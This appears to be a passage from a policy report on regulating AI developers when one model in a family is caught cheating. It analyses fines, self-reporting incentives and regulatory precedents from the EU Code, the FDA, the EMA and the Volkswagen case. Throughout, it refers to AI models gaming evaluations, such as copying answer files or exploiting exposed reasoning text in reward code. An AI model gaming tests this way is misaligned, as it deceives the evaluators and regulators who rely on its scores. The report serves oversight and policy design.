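At an audit rate of 10%, even the fourth cheat adds more to the expected fine under family fines than the 0.1F it adds under individual fines. Above an audit rate of about 37%, it adds less under family fines, because the regulator will probably catch one of the first three cheats anyway, so the developer already expects to be fined for the fourth model. If the regulator audits each model half the time, for example, the fourth cheat adds 0.25F under family fines and 0.5F under individual ones.

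The problem is worse after a finding. Once the developer has paid 4F because of A, a rule that fines each family only once imposes no further penalty for B. If cheating with B is worth 0.05F in the next round of audits, the developer will do it, although an expected individual fine of 0.1F would have deterred it. The regulator can fix this by setting a deadline for repairing the siblings and fining the developer again for any later breach.

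Family fines also deter a developer less if it cannot pay the full 4F. If its assets are worth only 2F, the average fine falls by half, to 0.69F for a shared fault and 0.2F for a private one. Individual fines are almost unaffected, because four independent audits at a 10% rate rarely catch more than two models. A developer could deliberately limit its fines by putting its models in a subsidiary with few assets.

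### When would a developer report itself?

The developer will often know about a shared fault before any auditor does. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of fines and found two advantages. The authority saves resources because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

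Under family fines, a developer that knows all four models cheat and keeps quiet has a 66% chance of paying nothing and a 34% chance of paying 4F. If it cares only about the average cost, it will report the fault only if the charge for doing so is below 1.38F. It won't report if the regulator still charges the full 4F, but a third of that, 1.33F, is just low enough. Reducing the charge this way hardly weakens deterrence, since a developer deciding whether to cheat still expects to pay about as much as before. A developer that dislikes risk would accept a charge somewhat above 1.38F in return for certainty.

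Under individual fines without follow-up audits, a developer that stays silent pays only 0.4F on average, so the regulator would have to forgive more than 90% of the full charge. Perfect follow-up audits would bring the average payment back to 1.38F. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s proposal for reduced penalties could therefore work with individual fines if the regulator follows up on its findings.

Under the one-third charge, even a small extra benefit from staying silent can stop the developer from reporting. If it expects another 0.3F in benefits from the cheating, it will report only if the charge is below 1.08F. The developer may also be able to repair the fault quietly. Suppose evidence in old logs would then expose each model with a probability of 5% instead of 10%. The expected fine would be 0.74F, and the developer would no longer report at a charge of 1.33F. A quiet repair is enough if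 the report is only meant to stop this developer's models from cheating, but it doesn't warn other companies that use the same component, or customers who relied on the old scores.

The developer could also admit to A alone, describe the fault as private and say nothing about the other three models. If the charge is F/3 for each cheating model, it would pay 0.33F for A and expect to pay 0.81F for the others, for a total of 1.15F, which is less than the 1.33F charge for a full report. The regulator can remove this advantage by raising the audit rate for the siblings from 10% to at least 12.7% after a partial report.

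### Why a developer might decline to look

A developer can report only the faults it knows about, and a discount large enough to encourage reporting may be too small to encourage searching. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared fault and a search would certainly find it. A developer that doesn't search expects to pay 0.138F in family fines. If it searches and reports any fault it finds, paying the one-third charge, it expects to pay 0.133F. The saving of about 0.004F would not pay for a serious search.

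If the search costs 0.05F, the charge after reporting has to be below 0.88F, or 22% of the full amount, before searching is worthwhile. In general, with c the probability of a shared fault and S the cost of searching, the charge R has to satisfy

R < 1.38F − S/c

The rarer the developer thinks the fault is, the larger the discount has to be. If the law required the developer to report whatever it found and offered no discount, searching would raise its expected payment from 0.138F to 0.4F, not counting the cost of the search. The developer would do better to avoid creating any records that might reveal the fault.

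The regulator can also impose a larger fine on developers that don't search for cheating. Suppose the family fine is 6F without a reasonable search and 4F with one. A search followed by a report at the one-third charge then saves 0.073F on average, which is more than the search costs. But a reasonable search is hard to define. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests, for example, missed the fourth incident. A rule that treated an honest but incomplete search as no search would discourage companies from starting one.

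Recent disclosures are a reason to be careful with large penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed cases of exposed reasoning text that outsiders would have had trouble discovering. Neither company was facing a fine for each affected sibling, and we don't know whether they would have been as open if they had been.

### Splitting one fine between two people

Wu and Bayer's team contest tests a form of joint liability. Only the contestant competes, but the contestant and the manager both state whether they want the team to cheat, and a computer picks one of the two answers at random. The fine falls either on the contestant alone or on both of them. The contest differs from fining siblings because it splits liability between a contestant and a manager, not between models, and because the total fine is the same whether one or both are liable.

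In theory, moving part of the fine to the manager gives the manager more reason to be honest and the contestant less. If the fine is high, the manager stops wanting to cheat before the contestant starts. If it is low, the contestant starts first and there is more cheating than before.

In the experiment, 248 participants played 20 rounds with the same teammate and opponents. The prize was 90, cheating made effort twice as effective, and an audit caught a cheating team 25% of the time. The contestant received two thirds of the team's winnings and, under joint liability, paid two thirds of the fine. With these values, the theory predicts that sharing a fine above 60 reduces cheating, while sharing a smaller one can increase it, so Wu and Bayer tested fines of 65 and 55.

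| Fine | Who pays | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating | Contestants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant only | 50% | 61.0% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| 65 | Both | 25% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| 55 | Contestant only | 50% | 62.4% | 44.6% | 80.1% |
| 55 | Both | 75% | 62.1% | 62.3% | 62.0% |

Sharing the high fine reduced cheating by eight percentage points, much less than the predicted 25. The effect appeared only in the second half of the experiment, where the estimated reduction was about 11 points. It was only marginally significant (p = 0.073), so it is weak evidence that joint liability works.

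The predicted increase in cheating at the low fine did not occur. A fine of 55 is close to the point where the prediction changes, so Wu and Bayer added a test with a fine of 40, where sharing should have raised cheating from 50% to 100%. Contestants cheated 58.2% of the time when they paid alone and 63.2% when both paid, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence against a large increase, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

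The clearest result is that managers cheated less when they had to pay part of the fine, whether the fine was high or low. Contestants, who now paid less, cheated more. An AI developer might see something similar if it charged fines to its own teams' budgets. Suppose one team maintains the reward code for all four models and another sells A. If only the sales team pays when A cheats, the team that could fix the shared code has little reason to do so. Making both teams pay might help, but the experiment suggests that the sales team could become less careful if it paid a smaller share.

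### What a fine on one company does to others

Deterring other companies may not require fining them. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution at 217 large US pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation at any mill in the same state fell by about 64% over the following year. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27%, but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fined mill improved little more than its neighbours. Shimshack and Ward conclude that the fine worked mainly by showing every mill that the regulator was willing to punish violations.

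The size of that effect is uncertain because regulators imposed only 24 such fines over nine years. They also did not impose fines at random. A state might issue one during an unusually bad year, after which violations would have fallen anyway, or as part of a wider crackdown. The study controls for time trends, inspections and lasting differences between mills, but it cannot rule out every such explanation. The mills also reported their own discharges, although several tests found no sign of dishonest reporting.

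Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) better separates cause from coincidence. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about violators whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should be similar in other respects, so a difference in how their neighbours behave afterwards is probably due to the publicity. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In a later presentation with the same title, Johnson (2022) reported that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected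 each of them.

The publicity improved workplaces only in areas with strong unions, and the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong. Johnson argues that employers made the improvements to avoid costly responses from their workers.

The best-controlled evidence comes from a randomised experiment with the US Internal Revenue Service. Boning, Guyton and colleagues, in *Heard it through the Grapevine*, studied 12,172 firms that seemed to be falling behind on taxes for their employees. Each firm received a visit from a tax officer, a letter, or neither. A visit raised the firm's payments in the next quarter by an average of $3,686. The firm's tax preparer had 23 other clients on average, and a year after the visit each of them was paying about $243 more per quarter. Over the year, these clients' extra payments added up to 1.2 times the visited firm's.

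About a quarter of the indirect total comes from the first two quarters, when the effect on other clients was too small to distinguish from zero. Without those quarters, the ratio would be about 0.9, which is still large. Boning and colleagues found the effect among clients of the same individual preparer, but not among clients who shared only the preparation company. Letters had much smaller direct effects and no measurable effect on other firms' total payments.

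Letters about a specific trading relationship can lead firms to correct their tax reports. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in Uganda where a seller and a buyer had reported different amounts for value-added tax. Letters about these relationships led the firms to correct 23.8% of the discrepancies, 14 times the rate without letters. Sellers made corrections even when only the buyers had received a letter, so the firms must have been talking to each other.

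### What carries over to a few AI developers

In all these studies, the authority acted against one party and others changed their behaviour without being penalised. That weakens the argument that a regulator has to fine B to deter cheating by B. The developer that owns both models will know about the fine on A, and so will its rivals.

The mill study also suggests that the size of a fine matters less than whether the regulator imposes one at all. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1% larger fine reduced violations in the state by a further 0.11%. Family fines quadruple the fine for a private fault in A. If that relationship held for larger changes, quadrupling the fine would reduce violations by only about another 14%. This is a rough extrapolation from 24 fines, most of them tiny for a large AI company, so regulators should not use it to set an amount. It does suggest that a regulator with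 limited resources should make sure it fines clear breaches before it extends those fines to siblings.

A small employer may learn about a safety penalty only from a local newspaper, whereas every leading AI developer hears about a major incident at a rival within days. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A testing firm that works for several developers can also pass on information, much as a tax preparer does. Rivals already know about most public incidents, so further publicity may add little. But they don't know how a regulator would respond, and they would learn something about that from the first fine.

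The same reasoning applies when the regulator does nothing. Shimshack and Ward expect companies to lower their estimate of the risk of a penalty when they see violations go unpunished. There are only a few AI developers and they all watch the same cases, so one conspicuous failure to act could weaken deterrence across the industry.

Honest developers may react too. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2007) found that many plants whose discharges were already below the legal limit reduced them further after a regulator fined someone else. Cutting pollution further is a clear benefit, but an AI developer might respond either by checking its training tasks more carefully or by delaying a sound model for fear of a false alarm. Family fines would increase that fear, since one mistaken finding would cost the developer 4F instead of F.

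A regulator would find it hard to tell whether these measures were working. Suppose there are 20 leading models, each with a 12.5% chance of cheating, and a fine reduces that chance by 64%. The expected number of cheats falls from 2.5 to 0.9. But even if the fine had no effect and the models were independent, there would be a 27% chance of seeing at most one cheat. Faults shared between models would make the count vary more. The regulator could learn more by counting how often each model cheats across many test runs, and by recording how many faults developers report before an auditor finds them.

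## What do existing rules do when one member of a product family fails?

Regulators of medicines and cars have long had to decide what one product's failure means for related products. The European Union wrote a rule on this for advanced AI models in 2025. It sets detailed conditions for using a good result on one model to reduce the checks on another, but is much vaguer about what follows from a bad result.

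### When one model's assessment lightens the duties on another

In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of voluntary commitments drafted by independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". Signatories must consider four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Copying answers on a coding test isn't one of the four, but it could be evidence of misalignment, which the chapter treats as a possible source of systemic risk.

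*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories to the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The chapter allows a developer to treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, the "safe reference model", judging each systemic risk separately. Before the developer can use A as the reference for B, A must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must have received the report. The developer must also know A's design and behaviour well and have no other reasonable grounds to think A's risks are unacceptable.

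B then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for B to cause the harm. B must score no higher than A on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference between the models that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think B riskier. The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

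If B qualifies, the developer can skip several duties.

| Duty | Normal rule | If B is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation during a full risk assessment | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the developer tries and fails to find any | Not required |
| Outside testing after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
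| Regular reports | The AI Office gets an updated report at least every six months on the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if B qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary of its report where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker imagines a developer training three sizes of Claude model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at once. The speaker says that if the developer shows Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very few specific things left to do for them. This fairly summarises the rule's purpose, but the remaining duties are not trivial. The developer must still run its own evaluations of B, justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office, monitor B after release and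 report serious incidents.

A developer can usually make this comparison only with its own models, because it must know the reference model well. The chapter presumes this knowledge for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the weights. It rarely has that for a rival's closed model, and even an open model may be released without enough information about its training.

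### Similar is not the same as related

Models that count as "similar" under the Code are not necessarily siblings in the sense used here. In the chapter, similarity depends on what models can do, how they tend to behave and what safeguards they have, not on whether they came from the same base weights or reward code. Two models trained separately by one developer could therefore qualify. Sharing base weights might not be enough if one model has more powerful tools.

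This approach makes sense for dangerous capabilities. If A can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker model with similar safeguards probably can't either. It works less well for cheating, because AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. B could score below A on every benchmark and still be much more likely to copy an answer file.

The chapter counts a model's tendencies among the relevant differences, but only *known* differences disqualify B from the exemption. If nobody has tested B for cheating, there may be no known difference to report, and the exemption also removes the external evaluation that might have found one. The developer's own evaluations are a partial safeguard if they test for cheating.

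Copies of the chapter differ slightly here. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, while the Commission-branded PDF requires only relevant ones. The PDF also lists architecture and affordances, meaning what a model's tools and setting allow it to do, among the differences to consider. This could matter for two siblings that differ only in their scaffolds, but both versions exclude B if the developer has any other reasonable grounds to think it riskier.

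A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Until then, a developer could in principle excuse a new model from external evaluation by comparing it with an old one that nobody had fully assessed. This probably matters little for the strongest new models, which would score higher than the old reference, but it could matter for smaller siblings.

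Some pairs that customers see as two products may not need the comparison, because the Code treats versions with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards as potentially the same model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so they seem to fit that description. If so, a finding on Mythos 5 would already be a finding on one version of a model that also includes Fable 5.

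### Six months to reassess a sibling

If A loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or complete every assessment it skipped. The clause does not restrict B in the meantime. It also does not specify who decides that A has lost its status, so a developer that is slow to accept a finding could start the six months late.

Other parts of the chapter may require faster action. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is a listed example of grounds for updating B's report, and an update requires a new full risk assessment "within a reasonable amount of time". If the developer then concludes that B's risks are not acceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing B, before going ahead.

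But the developer makes that judgement itself, and it is unclear whether B can stay on the market while the assessment is unfinished. The more natural reading is that it can, unless the developer has found a reason to restrict it. One could argue instead that B's earlier approval lapses with A's, because a developer may keep a model in use only if it has found the risks acceptable, but then the six months would have little purpose.

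The delay could lead to large losses. In the earlier invented example, restricting a sibling caused a loss of 1 unit every four weeks, leaving a cheating sibling in use caused a loss of 4, and B had a 44% chance of cheating given the finding on A. Over 26 weeks, the expected loss would be about 11.5 units if B stayed in use and 6.5 if it were restricted throughout. If the developer restricted B for a week, inspected the shared component and then decided whether to keep the restriction, the expected loss would be about 4.1, assuming the inspection gave the right answer.

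The Code demands much faster *reporting*. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. The initial report can omit the root cause, from which the AI Office would learn the most about B. The developer has to add the root cause later and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Replacing the reference model creates another gap. Suppose A fails and the developer names C as the new reference for B. If A's fault came from reward code that all three used, C may have it too. C would have to meet the same conditions as any reference model, including that there are no reasonable grounds to doubt it, but the clause doesn't explicitly require the developer to rule out a shared cause first. A simple amendment would require that check before another sibling could replace A, and apply the ordinary restriction rule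 to B until the check was complete.

### What the Commission can do about B

Unlike the voluntary Code, the AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require safeguards, fine companies, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the first tool of choice, with formal powers available if discussions are not enough.

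Some of these powers apply to the model and others to the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops the model or puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" to check whether the provider is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 93* then lets the Commission ask the provider for changes, but restriction, withdrawal or recall applies to "the model". Fines fall on the company and can reach €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The turnover percentage doesn't depend on how many of the company's models are at fault.

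Neither article automatically extends a finding on A to B. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If an evaluation of A traced the problem to reward code that B also used, the Commission could argue that the concern covered both. If it knew only that A had failed and that the same developer made both models, it would probably need to evaluate B.

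The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, and a prima facie finding that someone has infringed the Act, meaning the evidence appears sufficient at first sight. A 44% chance that B has a fault would not obviously meet that second test. But the infringement might be the provider's failure to reassess B after A's result, which could be much easier to prove.

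The regulation would let evaluators examine many of the components that siblings share. The Commission can ask for source code, weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, including at least every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access where this is needed to keep the evaluation confidential. That makes it harder for a provider to adapt to the test, but such an evaluation can't show whether the logs would have recorded cheating. The Commission would need a separate test with normal logging on, and its own record of the confidential one.

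Outside experts can carry out evaluations for the Commission. When it checks their independence, it has to consider their contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the provider concerned or any other provider. Including other providers is useful because several developers may rely on one testing firm, as the incidents at Irregular showed.

### Illinois audits the developer

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A developer that first qualifies after that date gets 90 days to comply. The other two states with comparable laws, California and New York, don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

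The Illinois Act places the audit duty on the developer, not on each model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check of whether the developer complies with the Act's requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must separately publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but this disclosure requirement does not oblige the developer to have an outsider test the model.

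An audit of the whole developer could be good at finding weaknesses that affect all its models. For example, an auditor might notice that nobody was responsible for keeping reasoning text away from reward code, which Redwood Research suspected was the underlying problem at Anthropic. Examining one finished model might never reveal that. But a developer could follow its framework perfectly and still release a model that copies answers, particularly if the framework covers only catastrophic risks. A clean annual audit is therefore weak evidence about whether A or B cheats, and if the auditor overlooks a flawed process, that mistake affects the assessment of every sibling.

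The size of the penalty may depend on how the state counts violations. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If one bad process led to defective reports on A, B, C and D, the state could fine the developer up to $1 million by counting one violation, or up to $10 million by counting four. Counting four would resemble penalizing the whole family, although each fine would still be for a defective report on one model.

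### A drug company's other applications

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a policy on spillover since 1991. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some generic drug makers had bribed FDA staff or submitted false data. Some had tested the brand-name drug in place of their own copy, much as an AI developer might benchmark a stronger model than the one it sells.

The FDA responded with what is now called the Application Integrity Policy. If the agency finds that a company has committed fraud or made untrue statements, and that this raises significant questions about the reliability of its data, it can stop its scientific review of the company's pending applications. The drugs may have different ingredients and treat different diseases, but the same company produced the evidence for all of them.

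The FDA has to establish the original wrongdoing, but it doesn't have to show that each of the other applications is false. The company has to show that its data can be trusted. The company is expected to cooperate with investigators, identify the people involved and remove them from positions of authority over FDA matters, commission a credible review that finds any other wrongdoing, and commit to a plan to prevent further wrongdoing. The FDA then inspects the company before resuming normal reviews. An application with unreliable data may need new studies.

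The agency can also limit the policy to part of a company. In 2009 it applied the policy to Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in India, where it had found falsified data, and stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from that site. It said at the time that it had no evidence that Ranbaxy drugs already on the market failed to meet their quality specifications. In this report's terms, suspending the reviews was a restriction and not a penalty.

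The equivalent for AI would be to temporarily stop relying on a developer's own test results after the developer had falsified one. That is a reasonable response when the developer cheated, but it fits less well when a model cheated without the developer's knowledge, because the developer's reports may have been honest.

### One laboratory and hundreds of medicines

In 2015 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) dealt with a testing firm that many companies had used. The companies had paid GVK Biosciences, a contract research company, to test whether generic medicines reached the bloodstream in the same way as the originals. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at the firm's site in Hyderabad, India, where the studies were run, had falsified volunteers' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) over at least five years.

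The EMA concluded that it could not rely on the site's studies, because the falsification of electrocardiograms was systematic, lasted for years and involved several members of staff. Other measurements showed whether a generic matched the original, so the EMA was inferring the reliability of those records from the falsified electrocardiograms.

The agency reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that had been studied at the site. Over 300 could stay on the market because enough evidence was available from elsewhere. The EMA recommended suspending around 700 others, and the Commission made the suspensions binding across the EU. Countries could keep a medicine available temporarily if patients depended on it, in which case the company had 12 months to provide new data.

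To return a medicine to the market, its company had to produce adequate data for it from another source. Nobody had to prove that the company had done anything wrong or that the medicine didn't work, and the EMA had no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness. India's government objected strongly and called off a round of trade talks with the EU.

This is the closest precedent to the Irregular incidents. Following the EMA's approach would mean discounting every result from a failed test setup, without assuming that every model had behaved badly, and keeping models available if their safety case had enough independent support. The precedent also suggests deciding in advance which models people can't easily do without, because suddenly restricting one used by hospitals, for example, could itself cause harm.

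### One certificate for a group of cars

US vehicle regulation explicitly uses one product to represent others. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues certificates for "test groups", sets of vehicles with similar engines and emission controls. The manufacturer generally tests the version it expects to pollute the most. If that version passes, the certificate covers the rest of the group, much as the Code allows a more capable model to represent a less capable one.

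Volkswagen defeated this system with software that detected official tests, turning the emission controls up during them and down for normal driving. Testing more cars in the same laboratory would have given the same reassuring result, because the flaw was in how the official test worked.

Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road instead. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen diesels emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, while a BMW tested in a similar way was generally within the limit. The BMW's result made a fault in the road test less likely. The EPA and California's regulator investigated, and refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the high road emissions. Volkswagen then admitted using the software.

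In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using undisclosed software in about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre diesel engines. The cars' certificates didn't cover them, because a certificate covers only vehicles that match the manufacturer's description, and Volkswagen had not disclosed the software. The EPA had to show that the cars shared the undisclosed design, but it didn't have to test every car.

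The agency told all manufacturers that it would add less predictable tests, rather than assuming that Volkswagen's other diesels also broke the rules. In November it accused Volkswagen of using a similar device in cars with 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen later acknowledged that the problem went back to the 2009 model year. Owners could eventually sell affected cars back, or have them repaired if regulators had approved a modification.

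The Volkswagen case is the clearest example of regulators widening an investigation in steps. They deemed cars with the same software faulty, withheld approval from the next model year, and tested cars with a different engine. An AI regulator could similarly act immediately on models that share the faulty component and audit the developer's other models with tests the developer can't predict.

### How the rules compare

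| Regime | What the products share | What triggers wider action | Who has to prove what | How a product is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA policy, 1991 | The company and its data | Wrongdoing that casts doubt on the company's data | The FDA establishes the wrongdoing; the company shows that its other data are reliable | An outside review, a corrective plan and an FDA inspection, with new studies if needed |
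| EMA and GVK Biosciences, 2015 | A testing site | An inspection that found systematic falsification | Inspectors discredit the site; each company supplies other evidence | Adequate data from elsewhere |
| EPA and Volkswagen, 2015 | Engine, emission controls and software | Road tests that contradicted official tests | The EPA shows that the cars share an undisclosed device; the company explains the results and proposes a remedy | An approved repair; otherwise the company buys the car back |
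| EU Code | Similar risks, capabilities and safeguards | The reference model loses its status, or a similar model has a serious incident | The developer justifies the comparison and reassesses the model | Another reference model or the full assessment |
| Commission's powers | Usually the provider; no rule based on shared components | Concern about a model, or evidence that the provider broke the Act | The Commission supports its measures with evidence; the provider gives access and can respond before a fine | A satisfactory evaluation, or safeguards that the Commission accepts |
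| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's safety framework | An annual deadline, with no finding needed | The developer demonstrates compliance to its auditor | The audit does not clear individual models |

Like the three older regimes, the Code puts the burden on the company once its evidence has lost credibility. But a drug company without acceptable data can't get a new drug approved, and a car without a valid certificate can't legally go on sale, whereas a new AI model doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The Office only receives a report on the model by the time of its release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. If the evidence for B loses credibility, B stays available until the developer or the Commission acts.

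Medicines also have a standard test for whether a copy matches the original, whereas researchers have no agreed test of whether B is as honest as A. Even a careful comparison could be out of date as soon as a customer gives B a new tool.

AI models also change after release. A factory has to make the same tablet each time, but an AI developer can retrain a model, change its filters or replace its system prompt without changing the product's name. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a developer to finish a new risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its earlier case for safety. Illinois requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model. Under both rules, people can disagree about which changes are large enough to count. A series of small updates could leave B quite different from the version the developer compared with A.

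Cars also receive software updates, so this difference is one of degree. The difference in recalls is sharper, because Volkswagen could buy back a car and a pharmacy can return unsold tablets, but a developer can't retrieve open weights once people have downloaded them. It can warn users and stop distributing the file, but copies and fine-tuned versions remain in use. Developers of open models therefore have to do most of the work of finding a shared fault before they release the first sibling.
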